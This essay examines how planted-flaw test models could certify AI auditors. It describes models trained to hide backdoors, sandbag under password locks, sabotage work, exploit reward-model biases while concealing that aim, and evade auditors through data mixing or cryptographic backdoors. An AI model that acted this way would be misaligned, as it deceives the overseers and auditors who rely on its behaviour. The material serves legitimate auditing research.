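# Certifying AI auditors against kinds of flaw not yet known

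## How AI auditors are tested with planted flaws

An AI audit is an investigation of an AI model by someone other than its developer, to find behaviour that is hidden or that nobody intended. Regulators, insurers and large customers have an interest in relying on such audits, so they need some way of telling a good auditor from a poor one. Researchers have worked on this by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking an auditor to find it. Such a fault is a planted flaw. A model that serves to examine auditors, whether it carries a planted flaw or is clean, is a test model. (Researchers call the flawed ones model organisms, a term from biology.)

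*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" broadly to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which covers staff interviews and computer security as well as models. Planted flaws test the narrower skill of investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, which *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment auditing.

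Examiners plant flaws in a model so that they know what an auditor should find and can grade the auditor against it. In an ordinary audit, they don't know the right answer. If an auditor finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names this uncertainty as one of the two major challenges for alignment audits, along with the amount of expert time they take.

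### Testing, certifying and accrediting

A planted-flaw test is a kind of proficiency test, an old practice in laboratories. For example, an organiser sends every participating laboratory a blood sample whose cholesterol level the organiser already knows, and compares their answers with that level. ISO/IEC 17043 is the international standard for organisations that run such tests.

To certify an auditor, a recognised body considers the test results and any other requirements it sets, such as training, experience or a code of conduct, then issues a formal statement that the auditor is competent for a specified scope. ISO/IEC 17024 sets the requirements for bodies that certify persons. An accreditation body assesses whether the certifier is impartial and competent to run its scheme. A certifier can pass that assessment and still examine people on too narrow a set of faults if nobody knows what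 other faults exist.

There is also a standard specific to AI, ISO/IEC 42006, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in the UK. It covers bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI. A BSI director told the newspaper City AM (*British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*) that without it there was a risk of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. The standard may well reduce that risk, but someone who is good at judging a company's procedures may not know how to find a backdoor in a model.

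### Three classes of flaw

A flaw class is a group of flaws that examiners treat as one kind for testing. Three classes come up most often.

A backdoor is behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on. For example, a coding assistant might write sound programs but add a security hole whenever a request contains a particular phrase. An auditor who looks only at the model's answers and never types the phrase will see a normal assistant.

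A hidden objective is an undisclosed aim that shapes a model's behaviour across many situations. For instance, some of the 56 test models in AuditBench have a secret geopolitical loyalty. Such a loyalty can appear as a slant across answers that each look reasonable alone, even if no single phrase triggers it.

Concealed capability, usually called sandbagging, means that a model performs worse in an evaluation than it could. For example, a model might know how to answer dangerous chemistry questions but get them wrong when tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built such models by password-locking, which means training a model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The examiner can then use the password to measure the ability that the model conceals. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage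 points higher with the password than without it on at least one evaluation, since otherwise the model might have lost the ability rather than concealed it.

These classes overlap. A password-locked model resembles a backdoored model because its password is a trigger, though the password unlocks a hidden capability rather than setting off bad behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to sabotage work at Anthropic while behaving mostly normally elsewhere. They could be classed as models with hidden objectives or as backdoored models whose trigger is any sign of Anthropic's internal work. Someone has to choose, and the choice affects what counts as a new class of flaw.

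That matters because a new instance of a class and a new class are very different challenges. A second backdoored model with a different trigger phrase and a different harmful behaviour is a new instance: the auditor has not seen this flaw, but knows that triggers exist and can go looking for them. A new class is a flaw that none of the existing descriptions fits, so the auditor does not know what to look for. Three terms keep the cases apart:

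- A known class is in the published tests, and auditors can prepare for it.
- A held-out class is one that the examiners have planted but have kept from the auditors.
- A novel flaw belongs to a class that neither examiners nor auditors have planted or described.

Examiners can build a test from a held-out class of flaw, but not from a kind that is still unknown, because they have to know about a flaw to plant it.

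### The auditing game of Marks and colleagues

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known planted-flaw test with human auditors. One group trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it without knowing what it was.

The planted objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, whether or not this helped the user, and to keep the exploitation hidden. A reward model is a second model that scores a chat assistant's answers in place of human judges during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training such assistants. Reward models are biased in that they score some features of an answer higher than people would.

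Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later rebuilt the model on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). They also described the three-stage training procedure originally used to plant the flaw.

1. The model trained on synthetic documents that describe 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes with chocolate in them, numbers with needless decimal places, country populations in parentheses and answers that end with a film recommendation. This stage gave the model the relevant beliefs. It did not yet train the model to act on them in conversation.
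2. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit the biases in its answers, first by fine-tuning on example responses and then by reinforcement learning. They kept a few of the biases out of this stage, as a check.
3. Finally they trained the model to resist attempts to draw the objective out. This fits the objective rather neatly, because one of the 52 biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer acknowledging that flaws in this kind of training might affect a model's behaviour. Keeping quiet was one more way of pleasing the reward model.

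Held-back biases help distinguish a model that has learned an objective from one that has learned only a set of habits. A model that had merely learned to put chocolate in recipes and decimals on numbers would exploit only those biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues held back five biases when they built their model, and it also exploited biases it had only read about. That is decent evidence that training had instilled something general, at least in the rebuilt model.

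Three of the four teams found the objective. Between them, the teams used behavioural tests (questioning the model and studying its answers), interpretability tools (which examine the model's internal activity) and analysis of the training data. According to Marks and colleagues, the fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. It lacked the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that interpretability tools need.

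The missing data was probably a serious handicap, because the first stage of training consisted of documents that describe the biases in plain English. If an auditor can search the training data after noticing odd behaviour, such as chocolate where it does not belong, they have a good chance of finding the text that caused it. Even the interpretability work had some help from these documents. Its main tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to label, and Marks and colleagues had also trained theirs on the synthetic documents.

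The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the teams presumably differed in skill as well as in access. It also can't be repeated with the same people, because they now know the answer. Anthropic instead had AI agents play the same game many times. A single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. These results are consistent with the human one, but the researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the figures may be unrepresentative.

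Other methods had limited success without the training data. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective when it spoke as the assistant, so they tried making it speak as someone else. When they had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples contained information about the biases, compared with 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried both methods on their rebuilt model, and after the concealment training both produced almost nothing. The rebuilt model had the same objective and nearly the same recipe as the original, so two methods that had worked on one model failed on a new instance of the same known class.

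The game also included no clean models, so it could not show how often an auditor raises a false alarm. In an examination built the same way, an auditor who reported a flaw in every model would get full marks. Taylor and colleagues did include clean models in their sandbagging game. In the first phase, the auditing team wrongly flagged all three as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers.

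### When a state did not choose the auditor

A company or government that picks its own auditor can interview the staff, ask for references, repeat some of the work and hire someone else next year. But a government may have to rely on an auditor that another government or a foreign company picked, and may never get to see the model being examined. It can then judge the auditor by little except its credentials. Legislators are already making laws on AI auditors, and agreements between states would depend even more on those credentials.

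The proposal that deals most directly with this case comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage. He led policy research at OpenAI for seven years, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels differ mainly in how much access the auditor has. An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access can also read its internals. Grey-box access lies in between.

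| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, parts of the training data, staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
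| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently selected teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Completely novel evasion techniques; unknown weaknesses in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

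Brundage and colleagues call the top level of assurance "treaty-grade", an idea they borrow from the verification of arms control agreements. They suggest that such audits may one day be needed to check whether the United States and China are keeping to shared safety standards. The audit is supposed to remain reliable even if the audited company is doing its best to cheat.

An auditor's test result depends heavily on the conditions of the test. In the Marks game, the team that failed lacked the training data, which auditors at AAL-1 do not usually get either. An auditor who found the objective by searching that data would have shown a skill that is of little use in an AAL-1 audit.

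The levels also largely assume that auditors are competent. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues list among the remaining assumptions that at least one auditor is honest and competent. More access and time let an auditor examine more, but they do not ensure that the auditor will recognise a flaw on seeing it. Evidence of that ability has to come from elsewhere, and a certificate based on planted-flaw tests is an obvious candidate.

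No such certificate seems to have existed in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues were then recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors (they use "accreditation" for the credentials of auditors), with a basic tier for knowledge of AI systems, audit method and ethics, and endorsements for specialities such as alignment or cybersecurity. Their outline of the programme does not specify how candidates would be examined. They also recommended an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke credentials, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States.

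Anthropic has used planted flaws to check its own audit procedure rather than to certify auditors. In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues published a test of the procedure on three saboteur models and two clean ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, while the agent alone detected only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, however, and the test gave no auditor a credential that a foreign government could rely on.

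A certifier could combine these kinds of flaw in one examination, giving an auditor some models with backdoors, some with hidden objectives, some with concealed capabilities and some that are clean. An auditor who finds the flaws and reports none in the clean models receives a certificate. A year later, a government that had no part in choosing this auditor might be waiting for the auditor's report on a new model with a fourth class of flaw, which nobody has planted in a test. The certificate's usefulness to that government depends on how much more likely this auditor is to find the flaw than one who failed the examination or never took it.

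## What a pass can and cannot show about unknown flaws

A government that relies on a certificate needs to know what the certifier is claiming about the holder. The certifier might claim that the holder found nine out of ten backdoors planted in a particular test suite (a set of test models with its scoring rules), or that the holder is competent to find hidden flaws in AI models. The same examination result could be used to support either claim, but the broader one covers flaws that nobody has ever put in a test. The certificate's designers therefore have to start by writing down the claim.

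### From an examination result to a claim

Designers of professional examinations have a method for this. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed that they write out every inference and assumption that leads from a test score to the conclusion people draw from it, then gather evidence for each, especially the assumptions that look weakest. On this account, a particular use of the scores is valid if the reasoning behind it is sound, and the test itself is neither valid nor invalid.

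Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, work with a later version of Kane's method, which has four inferences. For AI auditors they would look like this:

- Scoring: examiners turn what the auditor did into a score. For example, they have to decide whether "this model puts chocolate in everything" counts as finding an objective to exploit reward models.
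- Generalisation: they infer from the handful of test models in the examination to all the test models they might have drawn from the same pool.
- Extrapolation: they infer from performance in the examination to performance in real audits.
- Use: someone makes a decision on that basis, such as accepting the auditor's report on a foreign model.

All four have to hold, so a more ambitious claim needs more evidence. Margolis and colleagues consider scoring and generalisation much easier to support than the other two, because testing organisations have well-understood procedures for them. Extrapolation is hard even in medicine. A doctor who picks the right answer in an exam may not do the right thing on a ward, where colleagues and patients also affect the outcome.

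An argument of this kind may support only a limited conclusion. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* describes a checklist for judging how well people set up a surgical robot. The researchers had good support for scoring and generalisation, including agreement between independent raters who did not know whom they were rating. They had partial support for extrapolation, since candidates worked on a real robot. They concluded that the evidence justified using the checklist for trainee feedback but not yet for accreditation.

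### Five steps of novelty

The more a real flaw differs from the tested ones, the more a certifier has to assume.

1. A new instance of a known class, such as a backdoor with a different trigger phrase. Here the certifier needs only scoring and generalisation. The test models have to be a fair sample of the class, which examiners can support by using many of them and varying them widely. Even this much can fail, as it did with the two methods that worked on the original model in the Marks game but not on the rebuilt one.

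2. A known class that someone installed by another training recipe, meaning another procedure for putting the flaw into the model. The recipe in the Marks game left searchable documents about the biases in the training data, but a developer who instilled the same objective by reinforcement learning alone would leave none. The certifier has to assume that the auditor can detect the flaw itself, without help from by-products of the recipe. If the test suite contains several recipes for each class, the certifier can treat this as generalisation. Sheshadri and colleagues designed AuditBench to allow such comparisons, so it varies how the models were trained as well as what they hide. With only one recipe per class, the certifier is extrapolating.

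3. A new class whose trace existing methods can read. A trace is the sign of a flaw that a method detects, in a model's outputs, activations or weights. Nobody can give a current example, because a class stops being novel once someone describes it, but it is easy to imagine a past one. Suppose that backdoors were the only class anyone knew, and auditors looked for them by searching for inputs that abruptly change a model's behaviour. A password-locked model would be new to these auditors, yet their search might still find it, because the password abruptly changes what the model can do. The certifier has to assume that the new class leaves a familiar trace and that the auditor would not dismiss it as a quirk.

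4. A new class whose trace existing methods do not read. Suppose the same auditors examine a model with a secret geopolitical loyalty. Their search finds nothing, because the loyalty has no trigger. They will succeed only if they notice the slant in the model's answers and invent a way of measuring it. To claim that they would, the certifier has to assume that the examination measured a general skill, even though candidates could pass it with methods that already existed.

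5. A flaw in a new architecture, or in several models acting together. A new architecture may lack the internal structures that current tools read. With several models, each one may be sound alone. For example, one agent might have good reason to collect passwords and another to send files to outside contractors, and the harm might come only from the two working together. An auditor who has only ever examined single models has not shown that they would think to look at the combination. The certifier would be extrapolating to a different object of study as well as to a different flaw.

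This order reflects how much the certifier must assume, not how hard the flaws are to find. Anyone who chats with the model for ten minutes might notice a crude flaw of an entirely new class, while an expert in backdoors could miss a well-hidden one.

### Three readings of a pass

On the most generous reading, a pass shows general investigative skill. The teams in the Marks game had to notice something odd, guess at a cause and test the guess. It's plausible that someone who does this well with one flaw will do it well with another.

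Medicine has the best evidence that an examination can measure more than the ability to answer its questions. Margolis and colleagues cite a study in which heart attack patients had 19% lower mortality when a board-certified internist or cardiologist treated them. In another study, from Quebec, doctors' examination scores were still related to the quality of their care four to seven years later.

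But these doctors were mostly treating diseases that medical schools teach, so they had shown skill at new instances of known classes. None of the studies that Margolis and colleagues describe measured whether certified doctors were quicker to recognise a disease nobody had seen before. Most of the studies are also correlational. Margolis and colleagues report that Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, gave such studies little weight because their measure of good practice needs its own validity argument.

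A certifier of AI auditors would find even this sort of evidence harder to collect. Hospitals record deaths, but a flaw that an auditor missed may stay hidden and so never count against the auditor. The best evidence would compare auditors who passed with auditors who failed, but Margolis and colleagues point out that nobody can make this comparison for a compulsory licence, because people who fail never practise. If governments intend to make certification compulsory, the certifier should make the comparison before they do.

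A stricter reader would say that a pass shows only coverage of the tested classes. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) supports this view with a proof that no method can detect backdoors universally, without assumptions about the adversary, except in very small cases. Every method that works must therefore rely on some assumption about what the adversary did, whether or not its designer noticed. A pass shows that the auditor's assumptions fit the flaws the examiners chose.

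This reading is more convincing when candidates can prepare. If the classes of flaw are public, candidates can learn a routine for each one and pass without investigating anything. Margolis and colleagues similarly say that courses teaching a test's content can change what the test measures.

I don't think the theorem settles the matter, because it concerns methods, and an auditor is a person who can change methods after looking at a model. Pichler and colleagues themselves say that detection can work in specific scenarios. The strict reading is right that a pass by itself gives no evidence of wider skill, but that isn't evidence that the auditor lacks it.

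The remaining possibility is to treat the examination as a minimum, so that failing disqualifies an auditor but passing doesn't show whether they can find novel flaws. An auditor who can't find a planted backdoor, even with the time, access and standard tools they need, would probably not find a flaw that nobody has described. This reading requires only that skill with known flaws be necessary for finding novel ones, not sufficient. It also fits the ordinary purpose of professional credentials, which Margolis and colleagues describe as ensuring at least a minimum level of competence to protect the public.

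A minimum also has drawbacks. A researcher with one unusual and excellent method might fail on backdoors and still be the best person to look for a new class of flaw. If candidates can retake the examination until they pass, more of those who pass will be people who got lucky despite falling short of the standard.

Still, this is the reading a certifier can best defend with results on known classes alone. To claim general skill, the certifier would need to measure transfer, meaning success on flaws that differ in kind from those the auditor prepared for. Until then, a government has a reason to reject auditors who failed, but no figure for how often those who passed would catch a novel flaw.

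### What the missing figure does to the overall detection rate

Some arithmetic shows how much this gap matters. Suppose a share *k* of real flaws falls in known classes, and a certified auditor detects those at a rate *d*. The auditor detects the remaining flaws, which are novel, at a rate *x*. The overall detection rate is then

$$D = kd + (1-k)x$$

The examination estimates *d* but not *x*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With *k* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.9, the overall rate is therefore between 0.63 and 0.93.

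| Share of flaws in known classes (*k*) | Detection rate on them (*d*) | Lowest overall rate (*x* = 0) | Highest overall rate (*x* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.993 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Training auditors until they almost never miss a known flaw raises the floor from 0.63 to 0.693, but further training cannot raise it above *k*, which is 0.7. If examiners instead add classes to the tests until *k* is 0.9, and auditors learn to detect the new classes equally well, the floor rises to 0.81. The ceiling drops slightly, from 0.93 to 0.91, because more flaws now belong to classes in which the auditor misses one in ten. The distance between floor and ceiling is always 1 − *k*, so better performance on known classes does not narrow it.

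Ever higher scores on the same three classes of flaw don't show whether an auditor can find other kinds. A certifier who reports them is in roughly the position of a pilot in an old joke that Kane retold in his 1990 paper. The pilot announces that the plane is making excellent time thanks to a tailwind, but that the radio and compass are broken and the plane is lost.

The floor is also uncertain. It assumes that auditors detect naturally arising flaws at the same rate as planted ones, which may not be true, and it depends on *d*, which is an estimate. If an auditor finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, the observed rate is 0.9, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. At the lower end, the floor in the first row falls to 0.48.

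A clean report from such an auditor can still be useful. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw and that the auditor never flags a clean model. With the figures in the first row, a clean report reduces the chance that the model is flawed from 10% to between 0.8% and 4%. However, the flaws that remain may be mostly novel. If *x* is 0, the auditor misses 7% of all flaws because of mistakes on known classes and 30% because the flaws are novel, so about four in five of the missed flaws are novel. Raising *d* to 0.99 increases that share to about 98%.

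This calculation assumes that flaws arise at random, but a developer who plants one deliberately can read the list of tested classes and choose a flaw outside them. Then *k* is close to 0 and the overall rate is about *x*, which the examination does not measure. The bound is therefore useful for accidental flaws but nearly useless for deliberately concealed ones, which matter most when rival states rely on each other's auditors.

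### Estimating the share of unseen flaws

To use the bound, a certifier needs some idea of *k*, but nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know what share of the insects there belong to species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their statistical methods to software testing, treating each test input as an insect and the program behaviour it triggers as the insect's species.

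The simplest tool is the Good-Turing rule, which estimates the probability that the next finding will belong to a new class. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of findings. If auditors have reported 40 flaws in real models, and six are each the only one of their class, the estimate is 6/40, or 0.15.

This is reasonable because six of the 40 findings are each the only one in their class. If any one of these six were set aside, its class would be new to someone who had seen only the other 39. If the tests cover every class found so far, the certifier can take 6/40, or 0.15, as an estimate of 1 − *k*. With *d* = 0.9, the overall detection rate would then lie between 0.765 and 0.915.

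Böhme tried the rule on a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to another program to see whether it crashes. After 12 hours the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs for an image-processing library, and 447 paths through the library's code had come up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After a day it was 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer found no crash in a week, and the Good-Turing estimate is most useful in cases like this. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, when testers have found no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one.

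A certifier would have perhaps forty findings instead of many millions, so a few more could change the estimate substantially. If the next two flaws belong to two new classes, the estimate rises from 0.15 to 0.19 (8 of 42). If they belong to two of the classes seen only once, it falls to 0.10 (4 of 42).

A larger sample would help with that, but the rule would still count only flaws someone has found. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate and vulnerabilities the analysis can detect. If no method can detect a flaw's trace, that flaw never gets into the 40, however common it is. A high estimate is good evidence that the tests are incomplete. But the estimate also falls towards zero if auditors keep using the same methods and finding the same kinds of flaw, so a low one may not be a sign of progress.

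The figure also depends on how the classes are divided, which is a matter of convention, as with password-locked models. If the certifier merges two of the six single-member classes, the estimate drops to 0.10. If the certifier splits a two-member class into two, it rises to 0.20. The models are the same in both cases, so a certifier could easily make a test suite look complete by merging classes. The certifier should at least settle the boundaries before calculating the figure.

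Finally, the rule depends on the next finding coming from the same mix of flaws as the earlier ones. Developers adopt new training methods, which may bring new flaws, and anyone hiding a flaw on purpose has a reason to avoid the old classes. Böhme gives an example of a forecast that failed because the process changed. Ten minutes into one run, he extrapolated that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later. It had covered 83.3%, because the fuzzer adapts its search as it goes. He also notes that ecologists normally extrapolate only up to twice the size of their sample. By that standard, a certifier can learn something from forty findings about the next forty, provided that the mix stays the same, but little about what auditors will face after that.

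### Backdoors that no auditor can find

There may also be flaws for which *x* is zero for every auditor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can plant some backdoors that no feasible method can detect.

No examination could therefore justify a claim that certified auditors will find every possible backdoor. More practice or a harder test wouldn't change this. But the result doesn't show that undetectable backdoors exist in any commercial model, and it doesn't cover flaws that arise by accident. For an auditor with complete access to the model, it applies only to specific learning algorithms, so it doesn't establish that a large language model could hide a backdoor from white-box methods in this way. Many other backdoors remain detectable, and a certificate can still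 be useful for those.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives further reason to worry less about backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned training data, the usual approach in research on language models. A training procedure that teaches a model to recognise triggers can also be used to learn what they are, so a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs set off the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

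This offers auditors only limited reassurance, because reconstructing a backdoor's rule is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists, as Kaneko says. In reconstruction, the defender starts with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An auditor who opens an unfamiliar model has none and may have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

If examiners plant backdoors in the usual way, by training on poisoned examples, a defender could in principle reconstruct every backdoor in the examination. A hostile developer who controls the whole training process could use cryptography to prevent this. A pass is therefore no evidence that an auditor can find cryptographically protected backdoors, and the certificate should explicitly exclude them. A government that fears them needs assurance about how the developer trained the model, which it can't get by examining auditors.

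## Checking whether planted flaws resemble flaws that arise on their own

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. If planting a flaw leaves marks on a model that a natural flaw would not, candidate auditors can pass by finding those marks, even if they can't find natural flaws.

Suppose an auditor finds 90% of planted flaws in the known classes but would find only 60% if planting left no marks. If 70% of real flaws fall in known classes, the lowest possible overall detection rate drops from 63% to 42%.

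Unrealistic flaws would also invalidate measurements of transfer. If planted flaws of every class show similar signs of having been planted, an auditor that has learned to spot those signs will also succeed on held-out classes, and its success will look like general investigative skill. Examiners therefore need to check that the flaws in their test models are realistic before drawing conclusions about transfer.

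### Traces of narrow training

Most test models are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, often on examples about one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training can leave the subject readable inside the model even when the model is processing something else.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one at every layer as a list of numbers, its activation. Minder and colleagues took 10,000 passages of ordinary text and ran them through each model as it was before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones and averaged the result for each of the first five token positions:

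$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $j$ is the token position and $N$ is 10,000. Although the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference indicated what the fine-tuning was about. When the researchers converted the difference into the tokens it most resembled, they got "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. They also added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. One model had picked up a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

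They gave these readouts to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 test models had been trained on. The agent identified the broad subject for 82% of the models without questioning them, and for 91% when it had five chances to question each one. An agent without the readouts identified the subject for only 39%, even with fifty chances. The readouts were less useful for details, and the agent that had them scored at least four out of five on only 30% of the models.

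A candidate in an examination could use the same trick. The candidate would need the model's weights and an earlier version to compare them with, but anyone can download the earlier version if the examiners started from an open-weight model. An even earlier version would also work, since the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues used one from before the developer's own chat training.

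Ordinary training seems to leave much less of a trace than narrow training does. Training on a somewhat specialised field left a weaker trace, and broad chat training left little or none. Minder and colleagues suspected that narrow training causes overfitting: if every example concerns cakes, a model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference with the matching part from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, as overfitting would imply.

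If a shared subject causes the trace, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of web text. As few as 4,000 web passages reduced the trace substantially, and with 40,000 the agents' average scores fell to two out of five or lower. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B. An examiner who adds unrelated text may therefore end up with a more realistic model that barely has the flaw.

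These traces are sometimes realistic. A saboteur who fine-tunes an open-weight model on a narrow set of examples will also leave them, so auditors should look for them. But a more careful saboteur would mix in other data to reduce the traces, and an accident during broad training would probably leave none. Tests on models with readable traces can therefore support a claim that an auditor catches careless saboteurs, but little more.

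### Three criteria for a realistic test model

A readable trace is only one of the ways in which planting can distort a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed checking every test model against the base model from which it came, on three criteria:

- Behaviour installed. The model should show the flaw reliably when the trigger is present and rarely when it is absent. They measure both rates, because a model that misbehaves all the time hasn't learned to respond to a trigger.
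- General ability preserved. They compare the two models' accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and their scores on MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the quality of chat answers. For a specialised model they add a test of its field.
- Outputs natural. A language model sees examples of both models' written reasoning on school mathematics problems, then guesses which model wrote a new one. If it is right half the time, it is only guessing and the test model gets full marks. For activations, they use the method of Minder and colleagues and count how many of the recovered tokens relate to the flaw.

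Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier projects, all of which measured how reliably their models showed the planted behaviour. None of the projects fully reported their models' general chat ability. For the Marks game and AuditBench, Wang and colleagues list only the measurement of the planted behaviour.

They then re-examined two public suites. Pando, by Zhong and colleagues, consists of small models with a hidden rule for recommending whether to buy a car, such as saying yes to any car from 2010 or earlier. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of these models and found that they kept 85.7% of the base model's chat score but earned only 46.7% of full marks for natural reasoning. The second score means the judge could tell their reasoning from the base model's about 77% of the time. Some of the models had been trained on bare yes-or-no answers and could no longer give a reason when asked.

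The flaw can be planted without most of this damage. Zhong and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules to the same accuracy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. The chat score rose to about 94% of the base model's, and the naturalness of reasoning to about 88%.

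The retraining also changed what auditors could recover, but only one of nine methods, the logit lens, showed a robust relationship with changes in the validation scores. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words, and it improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat ability had improved most. Changes in the validation scores explained 25% of the variation in its results, beyond what the complexity of the rules explained.

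The other suite, the Model Organism Lottery by Szablewski and colleagues, has three harmless quirks planted in one small model by up to seven recipes. Across 19 of the resulting models, the logit lens tended to work better on those with better general knowledge (correlation 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and natural reasoning (0.58). In one pair, both models showed a quirk about baking cakes roughly 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary chat. The logit lens found fewer words related to the quirk in that damaged model. An auditor tested on it might fail with a method that would have worked on a healthy model.

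Damage can also make a flaw easier to find. Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI agent then audited the 163 versions that had learned the bias. For the gender bias, a tool that reads words from activations revealed less about the bias in models with better chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), but for the race bias it revealed more in models with better medical accuracy (0.49). An examiner therefore can't correct for damage by raising or lowering every score by a fixed amount.

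Wang and colleagues measured how often a model that chose the biased answer also explicitly used the bias in its written reasoning. The average was 79% for the race bias, 44% for gender and 9% for age. This rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of an auditor that could only chat with the model, though much of that may come from differences between just three biases. Even so, if an examiner happens to choose flaws that models readily put into words, candidates can pass just by reading what the models write.

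Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much other data as possible, but Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it made reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. The models picked up the formatting of the added conversations, so bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of their reasoning samples, compared with 1.5% for the base model. Wang and colleagues' medical models also had almost no readable trace to remove.

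Part of the disagreement comes from the kind of data, since Minder and colleagues added web text rather than conversations. But web text can also do harm, as the few Pando models trained on a mixture that included it lost over a third of their chat score. It is sensible to measure the trace first and add data only if there is something to remove.

Wang and colleagues prefer to average the weights of the flawed model with those of its base:

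$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{flawed}}$$

At $q = 1$ the model has its full flaw and all the damage, and at $q = 0$ it is the base model again. In one model with the age bias, reducing $q$ to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers about the same, and the bias fell below the required level only at 0.6 or less. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as $q$ fell. DPO followed by averaging gave the best combined scores for all three biases.

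All these scores measure realism by closeness to the base model. This is a good way to detect damage from planting, but a model with a natural flaw may differ from its predecessors in many ways, including some that help an auditor. Checking whether planted flaws resemble natural ones therefore requires examining natural ones too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are proxies and that people could over-optimise for them.

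### Flaws that nobody planted

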